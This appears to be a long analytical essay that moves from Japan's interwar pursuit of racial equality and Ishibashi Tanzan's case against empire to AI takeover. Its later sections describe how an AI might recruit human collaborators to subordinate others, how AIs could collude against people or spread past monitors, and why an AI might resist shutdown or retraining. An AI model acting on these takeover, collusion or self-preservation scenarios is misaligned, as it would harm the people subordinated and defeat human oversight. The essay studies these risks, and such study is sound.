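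The commission drafting the Covenant voted on the proposal on 11 April. Eleven of the seventeen delegates present were in favour, including those of Japan, France, Italy and China. President Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that the objections were too serious for it to pass without unanimity. The British delegation had opposed it, largely because the Australian prime minister, William Hughes, would not accept anything that might affect his country's immigration laws. Wilson also had to consider opinion in the western American states.

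Less than three weeks later, Wilson, David Lloyd George and Georges Clemenceau let Japan keep Germany's rights in Shandong, over China's protests. Wilson feared that Japan might stay out of the League if it lost on both questions. The Japanese state could therefore obtain rights in Chinese territory more easily than a general statement that its people deserved just treatment.

The proposal was narrower than its name, because it would have covered only foreigners from member states. A Japanese shopkeeper in California might have appealed to it, but a Korean in Seoul could not have, because Japan did not regard Koreans there as foreigners.

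The Korean independence movement made this obvious. Demonstrations began on 1 March, between the first and second versions of Japan's proposal, and the police and army put them down violently. *柳翠花紅 (日系移民問題和朝鮮統治論)* (Hsieh, 2008), a set of Chinese-language notes on a book by the sociologist Oguma Eiji, gives about 7,500 dead and more than 40,000 arrested by the end of May. The colonial government counted 553 dead. Newspapers in Beijing and Sydney wrote that a country which treated Koreans and Taiwanese as inferiors had no right to propose racial equality.

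The charge was fair, although it came from Sydney and suited Australia's position. It probably did not decide the vote, because Hughes objected to Japanese immigration and would have done so just as strongly if Japan had never annexed Korea. Japanese people did not win equal treatment by having an empire, and they might not have won it by giving the empire up.

### An ally, but not an immigrant

In 1921 Britain had to decide whether to continue its alliance with Japan. Russia and Germany no longer threatened either country in East Asia as they once had, and the United States disliked the alliance. *Studies in the Anglo-Japanese alliance (1902-1923)* (Daniels, Hunter and colleagues, 2003) traces American suspicion back to 1905 and says that Japan's wartime conduct in China and Siberia made it worse. It also finds that Korea and China had caused disillusion between the allies. Supporters of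 the League of Nations in both countries wanted the alliance to end, while more pragmatic politicians were ready to continue it.

Hughes was among those who wanted to keep the alliance with Japan. He valued Japan as a naval ally but still would not admit Japanese settlers. The Canadian prime minister, Arthur Meighen, argued against renewing the alliance because he feared a quarrel with Washington.

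Meanwhile the US Congress called for naval cuts by the United States, Britain and Japan. As EBSCO explains, Britain readily accepted an American invitation to a conference partly because its alliance with Japan was coming up for renewal. In Washington in December 1921, Britain and Japan signed a looser treaty with France and the United States, in which the four countries promised to consult each other about the Pacific. This treaty replaced the alliance, which formally ended when the treaty came into force in 1923.

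Japan lost its only promise of military help from a great power but kept its rank. The naval treaty of February 1922 allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, but it made Japan the third naval power, well ahead of France and Italy. Japan's expansion in China had helped to end the alliance, but its fleet still ensured it a place in the negotiations.

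Japan's naval power did not protect its emigrants from racial exclusion in the United States. In 1907–08 Japan had agreed to stop issuing passports to labourers bound for the United States, which let it control emigration itself and avoid an insulting law. In November 1922 the US Supreme Court held that Takao Ozawa, who had lived in the country for most of his life, could not become a citizen because he was not white. Congress then passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which excluded immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship. The act did not name Japan, but it mainly affected the Japanese because Chinese and most other Asian immigrants were already excluded.

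An ordinary quota would have admitted only about 150 Japanese a year, so Congress's refusal mattered more for the principle than for the numbers. When the Japanese ambassador, Hanihara Masanao, warned of "grave consequences", senators treated the warning as a threat, and the bill passed easily.

*Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* uses American treatment of Japan to distinguish three reasons one state might deny another's claim to equality. The state may be anxious about its own position, the rights that go with equality may conflict with its other interests, or it may fear that granting the claim would discredit ideas on which its domestic order depends. The third reason explains much of the American decision to exclude Japanese immigrants in 1924. American officials could accept Japan's battleships without changing any domestic law, but accepting Japanese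 people as potential citizens would have called racial exclusion into question.

By 1924 Japan had ruled Taiwan for twenty-nine years and Korea for fourteen. Its government sat as an equal on the League Council, but the United States had put Japanese emigrants in the same legal category as emigrants from China, which was still bound by unequal treaties. Anyone in Tokyo who had expected colonies to raise the standing of Japanese people as well as that of the Japanese state would have been disappointed.

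### Japanese critics of empire

Some Japanese writers had never thought empire worthwhile. The journalist Kōtoku Shūsui published *Imperialism, Monster of the Twentieth Century* in 1901, a year before the alliance with Britain and Hobson's better-known attack on the British empire. *Monster of the Twentieth Century* (Tierney 2015) provides the first English translation. Kōtoku described imperialism as a cloth woven from patriotism and militarism. In his view, soldiers, politicians and a few capitalists gained from it, while ordinary people paid the taxes and died in the wars. Businessmen said they needed foreign markets for goods they could not sell at home. Kōtoku answered that people at home were too poor to buy them, and that wealth should be distributed more fairly.

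He thought the imperialism that impressed the powers was a disease, so he did not offer a better way to impress them. He later opposed the war with Russia and then became an anarchist. The government hanged him in January 1911 for an alleged plot to kill the emperor, six months before Japan recovered its tariff autonomy.

Okakura Tenshin, also known as Okakura Kakuzō, is a less straightforward critic. He complained that the West called Japan civilized only once it had begun killing in Manchuria, and added that "fain would we remain barbarians" if civilization depended on the glory of war. Two years earlier, however, in *The Awakening of Japan*, he had defended the war with Russia and described Korea as a dagger pointed at Japan's heart. He resented having to win respect by fighting, but he did not conclude that Japan should leave Korea alone.

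The journalist Ishibashi Tanzan made the most practical case against the empire. He wrote for the business magazine *Tōyō Keizai Shinpō* and was briefly prime minister in 1956. His colleague Miura Tetsutarō had argued in 1913 that Japan could not afford to hold Manchuria, where it had taken over Russia's railway and lease. In July and August 1921, as the Washington Conference approached, Ishibashi proposed giving up everything, including Korea and Taiwan.

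Ishibashi asked readers to look at the accounts. Masuda's Japanese article on Ishibashi's case for abandoning Manchuria, *石橋湛山の“満州放棄論”*, reproduces his figures for Japan's imports and exports in 1920.

| Trading partner | Total trade with Japan, 1920 (million yen) |
|---|---|
| Korea, Taiwan and the Kwantung lease in Liaodong together | 915 |
| United States | 1,438 |
| India | 587 |
| Britain | 330 |

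The last three add up to 2,355 million yen, about 2.6 times the trade with the colonies. Ishibashi inferred that Japan depended far more on countries it did not rule. He also noted that Manchuria and the other territories could not supply enough of the coal, iron, oil and cotton that Japanese industry needed.

The figures are good evidence that Japan could live without colonies, but weaker evidence that the colonies were worthless. The colonies traded more with Japan than either India or Britain did, although they had only about 21 million people and India had some 300 million. Ishibashi's better point was that Japan did not have to govern a country to trade with it, and trade with an independent Korea could have continued.

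He answered the argument about overcrowding in the same way. In the thirteen years to 1918, Japan's population grew by 9.45 million, to about 60 million, while fewer than 800,000 Japanese lived in its overseas territories. He argued that a country that could sell manufactured goods could buy food. Harada (2018) supports him in *Why was Wilsonian-Taisho moment lost in Japan in spite of its economic success?*, writing that Japan prospered in the open international economy between the wars and that its growing domestic economy employed most of its people.

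Ishibashi also thought that the territories that were supposed to protect Japan were the most likely cause of an attack, because no one was likely to invade Japan itself and a war would probably start over China or Siberia. In January 1920 he had already described how a war between Japan and China might bring in the United States against Japan. Masuda, in *Tanzan Ishibashi*, attributes some of this thinking to the English writer Norman Angell, who argued that war between economically connected countries ruined both winners and losers.

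The part of his case that bears most directly on recognition is his claim that giving up the colonies would raise Japan's position. According to Suzumura, Yoo and colleagues (2011), in *Releasing Overseas Territories Increases the Status of Japan in the International World*, he expected colonized peoples everywhere to demand the same from their own rulers and to look to Japan as their leader. He thought Japan's 1919 proposal had failed because Japan did not practise what it preached. (Suzumura and colleagues also count China among its opponents, but China voted for it.)

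Ishibashi still wanted Japan to lead. He sometimes compared China to a spoiled child, and he was willing to consider fighting the other empires if they suppressed the movements that Japan's example had encouraged. In Shogo Suzuki's account, Japan was trying to impress the great powers, whereas Ishibashi wanted it to impress the people those powers ruled.

Usui's essay on Ishibashi's collected articles, *『石橋湛山評論集』について*, describes how Ishibashi raised and answered two objections to giving up Japan's territories. The first was that Japan might need them for economic and military self-reliance, and he called the belief behind it an illusion. The second was that it was unfair to ask Japan to give up land while other powers kept theirs. He replied that Japan was clinging to a small gain and missing a much larger one.

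In 1921 colonized peoples had no seats on the League Council, no say over American immigration quotas and control of few tariffs. Most of the governments that decided these matters had colonies themselves, and Japan would have alarmed them by encouraging revolt in India or Indochina. It might have won the admiration of millions of people but lost the goodwill of the states able to hurt it.

Ishibashi's trade figures had the same weakness, because Japan's best customers could shut it out. The United States raised its tariffs sharply in 1930, and Britain and its dominions agreed in 1932 to favour one another's goods. India restricted Japanese cotton cloth soon afterwards. Ishibashi had seen the danger, and complained that Britain demanded an open door in China while limiting access to India. But Korea and Taiwan could not have replaced those markets, and Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931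 gave other countries more reason to exclude it. Relying on trade was risky, but the loss of these markets does not show that conquest was safer.

His argument also came too late to show whether Japan had needed colonies to become a great power in the first place. When he made it in 1921, Japan already had equal treaties, a large navy and a place among the great powers. It could safely give up territory, which it perhaps could not have done in 1894. But Japan got its treaty from Britain that year without having any colonies, except, on some views, the Ryukyus.

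During the war years, Ishibashi departed from his position and accepted Japanese rule in Korea and Taiwan in print. Usui cites the explanation given by Matsuo Takayoshi, who edited the collected articles, that the authorities could close the magazine and Ishibashi had about sixty employees to consider. When Japan lost its empire in 1945, Ishibashi told readers that the country's prospects were bright. Masuda thinks Japan's later prosperity vindicated him, and on the economics it largely did. But post-war Japan had American military protection and, before long, generous access to the American market, neither of which anyone was offering in 1921.

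## Could people gain standing with AI systems by helping to subordinate others?

Some people who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans hope that rivalry among those systems will keep everyone else safe. The science-fiction writer David Brin has long argued for this. His *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes AI systems diverse enough to check one another, so that none becomes a monolith. He would include people "to whatever extent we are capable". Under that condition, people with nothing to contribute might be left out, as Korea was left out of the balance among the great powers.

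Writers on AI have looked for lessons in Cortés's conquest of Mexico but apparently not in Japan's rise. The analogy between Japan and people who might help AI systems subordinate others may therefore turn out to be a bad one.

### A balance among AI systems, and whom it covers

Brin argues that societies restrain powerful people through rival lawyers, businesses and scientists who expose one another's faults. In *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities* (2026), he calls this the only method that ever tamed human predators. His earlier post, *Can Dumb Apes Plan for Future AI* (2023), describes what this method would require among AI systems. The most powerful systems would have to be separate individuals, since the parts of one company's or government's system cannot be rivals. They would need rewards, such as memory and processor space, for exposing one another's faults. Those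 that grew while behaving well could reproduce by splitting into smaller systems, which would keep the competition fair.

Others have described similar arrangements. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* imagines people looking up at many different "mega minds" that hold one another to account. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sets out a legal version in which the people, the state, businesses and AI each check the others' power, supported by competition law and individuals' rights to contest decisions.

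Brin also thinks AI systems might choose rivalry for themselves, because intelligent minds would notice that open, competitive societies have been far more creative than hierarchies. This gives them a reason to compete with one another, but less reason to let people take part.

Rivalry among AI systems would protect people only if the systems counted harm to people as a fault worth exposing. A lawyer exposes an opponent's misconduct because a court will punish it, and Brin himself writes that competitive systems soon dissolve unless someone makes the rules. The great powers policed one another in East Asia, as when three of them made Japan give back Liaodong, but none defended Korea. AI systems might likewise have strict rules about what they took from one another without having any to protect people.

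*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a stronger objection. Yudkowsky argues that if twenty superintelligent systems with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Unlike people, they could read one another's code well enough to trust one another's commitments. If people had one AI check another's designs for hidden dangers, the designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that let the designs through. A checker able to verify that commitment would have a reason to accept.

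This holds only if the systems can verify commitments that people cannot, which is uncertain. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* suggests that AI systems with very different architectures might find it hard to coordinate, which supports Brin's view. But people could be left out without a conspiracy. The powers never had to agree on a plan against Korea, because each wanted something else more than Korea's independence.

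A balance could also be unstable. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that a single AI system with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilize a whole group of them. It also notes that playing AI systems against each other is hard to formalize. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* gives more reason for hope, arguing from evolutionary biology and game theory that powerful agents often settle into arrangements in which none subjugates or destroys the others. But its examples are of mutually powerful agents, so how much they reassure us depends on how much power people would still have.

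### Peers, allies and dependents

Japan was an armed peer. Britain wanted its fleet and feared losing it to Russia, so Japan could punish Britain for breaking a promise. People would be in a similar position only while they could withhold something AI systems needed or use something those systems feared.

Tlaxcala, in central Mexico, was an ally with its own force but a much weaker hand. It was an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory. Its army fought Hernán Cortés in September 1519 before its leaders allied with him, and it sheltered him in 1520 after the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, estimates that the final assault in 1521 involved about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. (He describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking of rebelling, but the Aztecs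 had never conquered it.)

Kokotajlo writes that Spain later betrayed its allies and took control of the whole region in violation of its treaties. Tlaxcala did lose its sovereignty, but it kept more rights than this suggests. The Spanish crown governed the province directly, whereas it let private Spaniards collect tribute and labour from most conquered towns. Tlaxcalan nobles ran a council that kept its minutes in Nahuatl, their own language, and sent delegations to Spain to defend the province's privileges. In 1535 the emperor Charles V granted the city a coat of arms and promised never to give the province away.

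Tlaxcala still lost its independence and had to accept a Spanish official. It paid tribute in maize, although its leaders insisted that Cortés had promised them an exemption. Epidemics killed most of its people. Seventy years after the conquest, Tlaxcalans were still earning privileges by helping Spain control other peoples. In 1591, Tlaxcala sent about 400 families to settle the northern frontier, among peoples Spain had failed to subdue, in return for noble status and freedom from tribute.

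Huexotzinco, a neighbouring ally, did much worse. Its council wrote to the king in 1560 that the town had joined the Spanish more willingly than Tlaxcala had, yet now faced a crushing tribute. Both towns had helped Spain in the same war, so helping did not guarantee a particular reward.

Empires needed dependent collaborators even though these people had no force of their own. The British historian Ronald Robinson explained why in a "sketch for a theory of collaboration" that he first presented at an Oxford seminar in 1969. European empires had too few officials and soldiers to govern everyone directly, so they relied on local people to keep order, collect taxes and open markets. These collaborators had to maintain two bargains, one with the empire, which gave them position or protection in return for their help, and one with their own society, where they needed enough of a following to provide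 that help. If the empire demanded too much, they lost their following and became useless to it. Robinson thought that collaboration helped to create and sustain empires, and that empires ended when they ran out of collaborators.

On this theory, even a dependent has some leverage. Japan could not easily have replaced the Koreans in its military police, for instance. But the leverage lasts only as long as the dependent is needed, as the pro-Japanese Iljinhoe found when Japan dissolved it soon after annexing Korea.

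Copying an AI system is far easier than training and paying another colonial official, so an AI system that needed human help to gain control might replace its helpers much sooner than any empire could. Robinson's account of how empires ended is also less reassuring in the case of AI, because a ruler that can staff its own administration has no reason to leave when its collaborators resign.

### Why an AI system might want human help

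Kokotajlo argues that conquerors often win before they are overwhelmingly strong, so AI systems powerful enough to subordinate people might still ask for human help. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, some cannons and 13 horses. Kokotajlo credits Cortés's success to somewhat better technology combined with skilful diplomacy, which turned local enemies of the Aztecs into an army.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover might look more like humans with AI advisers fighting humans without them than like humans fighting robots. By the end, the advisers could be the real rulers, with the people who obeyed them suppressing those who did not. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. But the cases do show that a small force can conquer a large society with the help of some of its neighbours, at least where those neighbours already hate it.

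His cases are also evidence against relying on rivalry among the strong to protect the weak. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him before he could finish his conquest. Francisco Pizarro's men fought a civil war while they were still subduing Peru. The Aztecs and Incas were conquered anyway, and Kokotajlo expects that AI systems could also conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another.

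Rivalry might give AI systems a reason to seek human allies sooner. Cortés hurried partly because another Spaniard might have conquered Mexico first. An AI system that expected competitors to overtake it might similarly try to take control before it could succeed alone, and human help could then decide the outcome. People could rent property and servers for it, operate equipment, or use their positions in companies and governments on its behalf. In return, it might promise to treat them better than everyone else once it was in charge.

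An AI system's early attempt to take control could fail, as Cortés's nearly did. People would have the most bargaining power at this stage, when the system was strong enough to try but too weak to succeed without them.

### A game with two groups

Suppose an AI system asks each of two groups of people, A and B, to help it subordinate the other. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher ones are better.

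| | B refuses | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2; B gets 3 if the AI keeps its promise, −2 if it later discards it |
| **A helps** | A gets 3 if the AI keeps its promise, −2 if it later discards it; B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If A expects B to help, A should help too, because A gets −1 by helping and −2 by refusing, whether or not it trusts the AI.

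If A expects B to refuse, A's better choice depends on the probability *p* that the AI keeps its promise. Helping alone gives A an average of 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2. Refusing gives A 2, so helping is better only if *p* is above 0.8.

When *p* is below 0.8, each group does best by doing what the other does, so both refusing and both helping can be stable outcomes. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. The groups can end up in the worse outcome, where both help, even if neither is greedy. If *p* is 0.5, A should help once it thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to help. Even if A is certain that the AI will break its word, it should help if it thinks B is more than 80 per cent likely to do so, because being the only group to refuse is the worst outcome.

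When *p* is above 0.8, each group does better by helping, whatever the other does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both groups help and get −1 each, although each would get 2 if both refused. A promise to refuse no longer works unless something enforces it, because each group would gain by breaking it.

The two groups are therefore collectively worse off if the AI is more trustworthy towards its helpers. An AI system known for rewarding its allies could divide people more easily than one that everybody expected to cheat. Spain's treatment of Tlaxcala would have strengthened such a reputation, and its treatment of Huexotzinco would have weakened it.

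The result depends on helpers faring better than a group that refused alone. If the AI treated everyone equally badly once it had won, fear of what the other group might do would give neither group a reason to help. In practice, a conqueror that wants collaborators will try to make sure helpers fare better, by rewarding help or punishing resistance. The game also leaves out guilt, loyalty and the chance that both groups would lose even if they refused together.

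### What happens when AI needs people less

An AI system might also offer terms to people in general. The hope is that humans and AI will need each other, so both gain from cooperating. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that such a relationship would not last as AI became more capable.

It distinguishes what people had before AI from what they would get if bargaining with AI failed. Bargaining guarantees them only the second, which may be much worse. The Korean ministers who gave way in November 1905 presumably preferred signing the treaty to what Japan might have done otherwise, but it still left Korea worse off than if Japan had never come.

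The first premise is a definition, under which a relationship counts as mutualism only while people are better off than they were before AI. Someone could prefer a stricter test, such as whether people get a fair share of what AI produces.

The second is that people stay above that level only if they have enough leverage over the AI or it is sufficiently aligned with them, meaning it gives enough weight to their welfare. Leverage comes from the output the AI would lose without human help and the damage people could do if bargaining failed. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as before only if the lost output and the damage, as shares of what the AI could produce, add up to more than the share of resources people need.

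For example, suppose people need 10 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, it could give them that 10 per cent and still be better off, though it could also bargain hard and push them below their old standard. If it would lose only 5 per cent, and people could destroy only another 2 per cent, an AI that didn't care about them would do better by offering less.

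The third premise is that this leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it from the model, reasoning that the dependence on people would end once AI can do all human work and robots can run the supply chain for computing. Any damage people could do would also shrink relative to what AI could produce. This is the premise an optimist would doubt, because new tasks for people might keep appearing. Mohseni accepts that the dependence need not end in that case.

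These three premises together imply that, in the long run, mutualism survives only if AI remains sufficiently aligned. How aligned it must be depends on its goals. If an AI can always use more resources, then as it becomes more capable, it gives up more by leaving each unit to people, and the alignment required approaches perfection. An AI with limited wants would need less alignment.

The fourth premise is that AI stays aligned only while something reliably penalizes misaligned versions. A version that leaves resources to people has less to grow with, so a selfish version that keeps everything will spread unless it suffers some loss. Developers might retire it, for instance, or customers might leave. Suppose aligned systems leave 10 per cent to people, and monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30 per cent of what they have. The expected penalty is 15 per cent, more than the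 10 per cent that aligned systems give up, so the selfish systems die out. If monitors catch only a quarter, the penalty falls to 7.5 per cent and the selfish systems spread. The final conclusion is therefore that lasting mutualism requires reliable penalties.

This result applies to Brin's proposal that AI systems watch one another, because each system that becomes selfish is also one fewer honest monitor. With the numbers above, the checks hold while less than a third of the systems are selfish and fail above that share. So Brin's scheme could work, but only if most of the systems cared about people to begin with.

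Mohseni also argues that AI systems would bid against one another for human partners, which would raise what people received, but only up to the value of their contribution. If AI systems no longer need a contribution, competition will not make them bid for it. Where several similar groups of people can supply the same thing, an AI can play them off against one another until each group accepts no more than it would get without a deal. Would-be collaborators face the same problem, because the more of them there are, the less an AI needs to offer each one.

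The argument is persuasive if its assumptions are right, but it does not imply that people must end up worse off. If an AI system could achieve all its goals without taking anything from people, mutualism would end, but people could carry on as before. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

People who use AI to seize power for themselves are a separate danger from collaborators, who would dominate others to please an AI. If AI systems remain tools, Mohseni notes, people will be bargaining with whoever controls the systems, and everyone else will depend on how much those controllers care about them. In one of the paper's examples, a small group controls the computing that AI needs. That group stays better off than before AI until the systems are nearly independent, while the rest of the population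 needs goodwill much earlier. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* also raises the possibility that rival groups of people would bid for a powerful AI's allegiance. Using AI to seize power could be hard to tell apart from collaboration, and in Kokotajlo's scenario it turns into collaboration without the people in charge noticing in time.

### Why a bargain might not hold

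Goldstein, a philosopher, studies whether people and AI systems of roughly human-level power could keep the peace when their goals conflicted. War is wasteful, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, each can expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than that.

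Wars happen because the sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually bad between people and AI. AI abilities are hard to measure, and the two sides have never fought a war from which to judge the odds.

Trust would be difficult because the balance of power would keep changing. People have little reason to believe that AI systems will keep to today's terms if those systems are going to be much stronger next year. People might then attack while they still could, or the AI systems might expect this and attack first. Goldstein's examples of sudden shifts that made war more likely include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked Russia. Some compromises would themselves change the balance. Letting people switch an AI off would make the AI weaker, and letting it improve itself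 would make people weaker.

The two sides might also have no shared limits. Human enemies can agree to spare civilians or cities because both sides have them. AI systems might have neither, and their data centres might be in human cities.

Goldstein treats humanity as one side, but the trust problem seems worse for a group that helps an AI against other people. The group helps first and must wait for its reward until the AI has won and needs the group less. Japan guaranteed Korea's independence while it needed Korean territory for the war with Russia, then imposed a protectorate soon after winning.

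In the two-group game, this is a reason to think that *p* is below 0.8 for a dependent collaborator, so refusing makes sense if the other group refuses too. A group with its own force might reasonably expect a higher *p*. None of this reasoning covers systems vastly stronger than people, which Goldstein sets aside because bargaining no longer applies, just as people do not bargain with ants.

### Standing without subordinating anyone

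The best reply to this argument is that a well-aligned AI system would never ask one group of people to subordinate another. People would then not start competing for standing in this way, and the system could treat a rival's mistreatment of people as a fault and expose it. Experiments can partly show how current models behave towards people.

But one well-aligned AI system would not be enough. Mohseni finds that when several systems care about people to some degree, each would rather leave people's welfare to the others. If some system with resources of its own cares too little, it takes a growing share of resources from the others, and what people receive eventually falls to the pre-AI level or below. An AI aligned with one company or country could also be willing to help it against the rest.

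People could also make a binding agreement to refuse. In the invented game, a penalty of more than 1 for helping would make refusal the better choice whatever the other group did, even if the AI always kept its promises. A lone helper would then get less than 2, and if both groups helped, each would get less than −2. But someone would have to impose the penalty before the AI was strong enough to protect its helpers.

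The Western treaty powers discouraged separate deals with Japan by pressing Italy to drop one and by relying on the most-favoured-nation clause, which extended any concession made to one power to the others. Human groups could likewise insist that any protection an AI offered to one of them go to all, which would remove the reward for making a separate deal. The treaty powers could enforce their rule because they were stronger than Japan. People would have to agree on theirs while AI systems still needed them, and they would have to hold far more groups together. They would have a reason to try, because in Mohseni's model a coalition that jointly controls something an AI needs can hold out for better terms than competing suppliers can.

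Law and trade might give people standing without any such confrontation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the fact that the law now treats AI systems as property. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect the owner to switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. People and AI are therefore also in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would do better in peace but neither can trust the other.

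Salib and Goldstein would give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A single contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But small exchanges would be enforceable, such as people providing computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. As the exchanges continued, each side would have more to lose from a war. The two sides would then be in an assurance game, in which peace is stable if each side expects it from the other, and the new rights would signal that people intended to cooperate.

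This could work without either side admitting the other to its political community. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote. Siam is a loose historical parallel, since it ended its unequal treaties without conquering anyone.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than most predict. Even if AI were better at every task, it might be so much better at some that it would gain by leaving the others to people. They concede that the rights they propose would do little good if this stopped being true. Mohseni likewise argues that trade restrains an AI only while it gains more from trading than from taking what it wants, and that trade with people becomes less valuable to the AI as it needs them less.

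An AI could also recruit helpers through trade. A contract for servers or security guards looks much the same whether or not the buyer means to use them against other people. Courts already refuse to enforce agreements to commit crimes, and they would have to apply that rule to AI buyers and the people who worked for them.

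## How AI models treat people and other AIs in experiments

People could gain standing by helping AI systems only if those systems treated helpers better than everyone else. Researchers cannot yet watch AI systems distribute power, but they can test whether current models sort people and AIs into groups, and whether those models treat people better or worse depending on some kind of closeness to AI.

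The large language models in these tests learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they might be expected to pick up human habits of group loyalty. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, favoured their own group and disparaged others, as did some models further trained to follow instructions. But "we" in such a sentence can mean any group of people, so the result doesn't show that a model counts itself as one of a group of AIs.

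### Favouritism between groups of agents

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people divide rewards between strangers and know only which group each stranger belongs to. They created 64 agents, all running on the small model gpt-4o-mini. Each had a memory and played a pupil at a boarding school.

In one setting, the researchers split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human, although no real people took part.

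An agent chose one of thirteen columns, each of which gave points to two other pupils. It never gave points to itself and knew only which group each pupil belonged to. Column 7 gave both pupils the same number of points. When the pupils came from different groups, lower-numbered columns favoured the agent's group-mate. The experiment used three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the other pupil lost for each point the group-mate gained.

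| Payoffs | Column 1 (group-mate / other pupil) | Column 7 (each pupil) | Average column when the other group was agents | Average column when the other group was "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 12 / −21 | 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal penalty | 18 / 6 | 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half penalty | 19 / −14 | −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

In the all-agent setting, the averages stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 when both pupils came from the same group, so the agents were close to neutral. When the pupils came from different groups, the agents favoured their group-mates with all three sets of payoffs, even where the other pupil lost more than the group-mate gained. One agent's stated reason for choosing column 1 was to "support my own group member the most".

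The effect was largest with the half penalty, but column 1 in that condition also gives the two pupils a combined 5 points, compared with −4 in column 7, so an agent that only wanted a higher total would also have had a reason to leave the middle. A preference for higher totals cannot explain the equal-penalty result, because almost every column there adds up to 24. The agents weren't simply choosing low-numbered columns either, because the favouritism moved to the high-numbered columns when the researchers swapped the rows. The favouritism also grew over repeated trials.

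When the agents believed the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared with all three sets of payoffs. Wang and colleagues think models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when they believe they are dealing with humans. The restraint weakened when the agents doubted that the other group was human.

The agents in the all-agent setting discriminated against other agents over a meaningless label, so the result is not evidence of solidarity among AIs. Where the boundary did separate AIs from people, the agents treated both sides alike. This is mildly reassuring, although it comes from one small model that was playing a child and may have been imitating how children treat their classmates. A restraint that depends on recognizing someone as human would also fail when an AI didn't recognize a person as one, just as the standard of civilization protected only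 those whom the "civilized" states recognized.

### Choosing between human and AI writing

A model that prefers the way AI writes might favour AI without knowing whom it is dealing with. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias*, using descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person and others by language models. The researchers asked models which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. They showed every pair of descriptions in both orders, because some models tended to choose whichever text came first.

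To test whether the AI text was better, thirteen research assistants made the same kinds of choices, six for each type of text, without knowing who had written each version. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI-written version.

| Type of text | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
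|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89 | 36 | 66 | 29 |
| Scientific papers | 78 | 61 | 60 | 49 |
| Films | 70 | 58 | 56 | 57 |

Models chose AI-written text more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. The evidence of bias is strongest for products, where people preferred the human-written advertisements and models clearly did not. It is weaker for films, partly because the models wrote their summaries from only a title and a year, so the AI and human versions could differ in content as well as style.

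Six people per type of text is a very small baseline. Models may also notice useful details that people skim past, such as a fuller list of features. Laurito and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out real differences in quality. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3.1, are now old, and the exact rates may be different for newer models.

If current models share the preference, it could still affect people's livelihoods. Suppose a shopper's AI assistant is choosing between two sellers of the same product, and only one had GPT-4 write its advertisement. At the rate in the table, the assistant would pick that seller about eight times as often as the other. Job applicants and scientists seeking readers could be put at a disadvantage in the same way if they don't use AI to write.

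Laurito and colleagues call the price of a good writing model a "gate tax", which people would have to pay to get a fair hearing. Those who cannot afford it or prefer to write for themselves would lose out. If everyone paid, they would all bear the cost and nobody would gain an advantage. They also consider a more speculative future, in which companies keep the best models to themselves and their AI agents trade mostly with one another, leaving ordinary people at the edge of the economy.

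This is the clearest evidence here that closeness to AI can change how a model treats a person. But the seller is close to AI only in the sense of using a writing tool. The seller has not made a deal with an AI or helped it control anyone, and the effect can occur without the model having any information that the seller exists.

### Enthusiasm for AI as a subject

Models also seem to overrate AI as a field of work and study. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When they asked for the five best investments, subjects to study, careers or start-up ideas, AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists and usually came first. This result alone does not show bias, since AI may have been a good answer.

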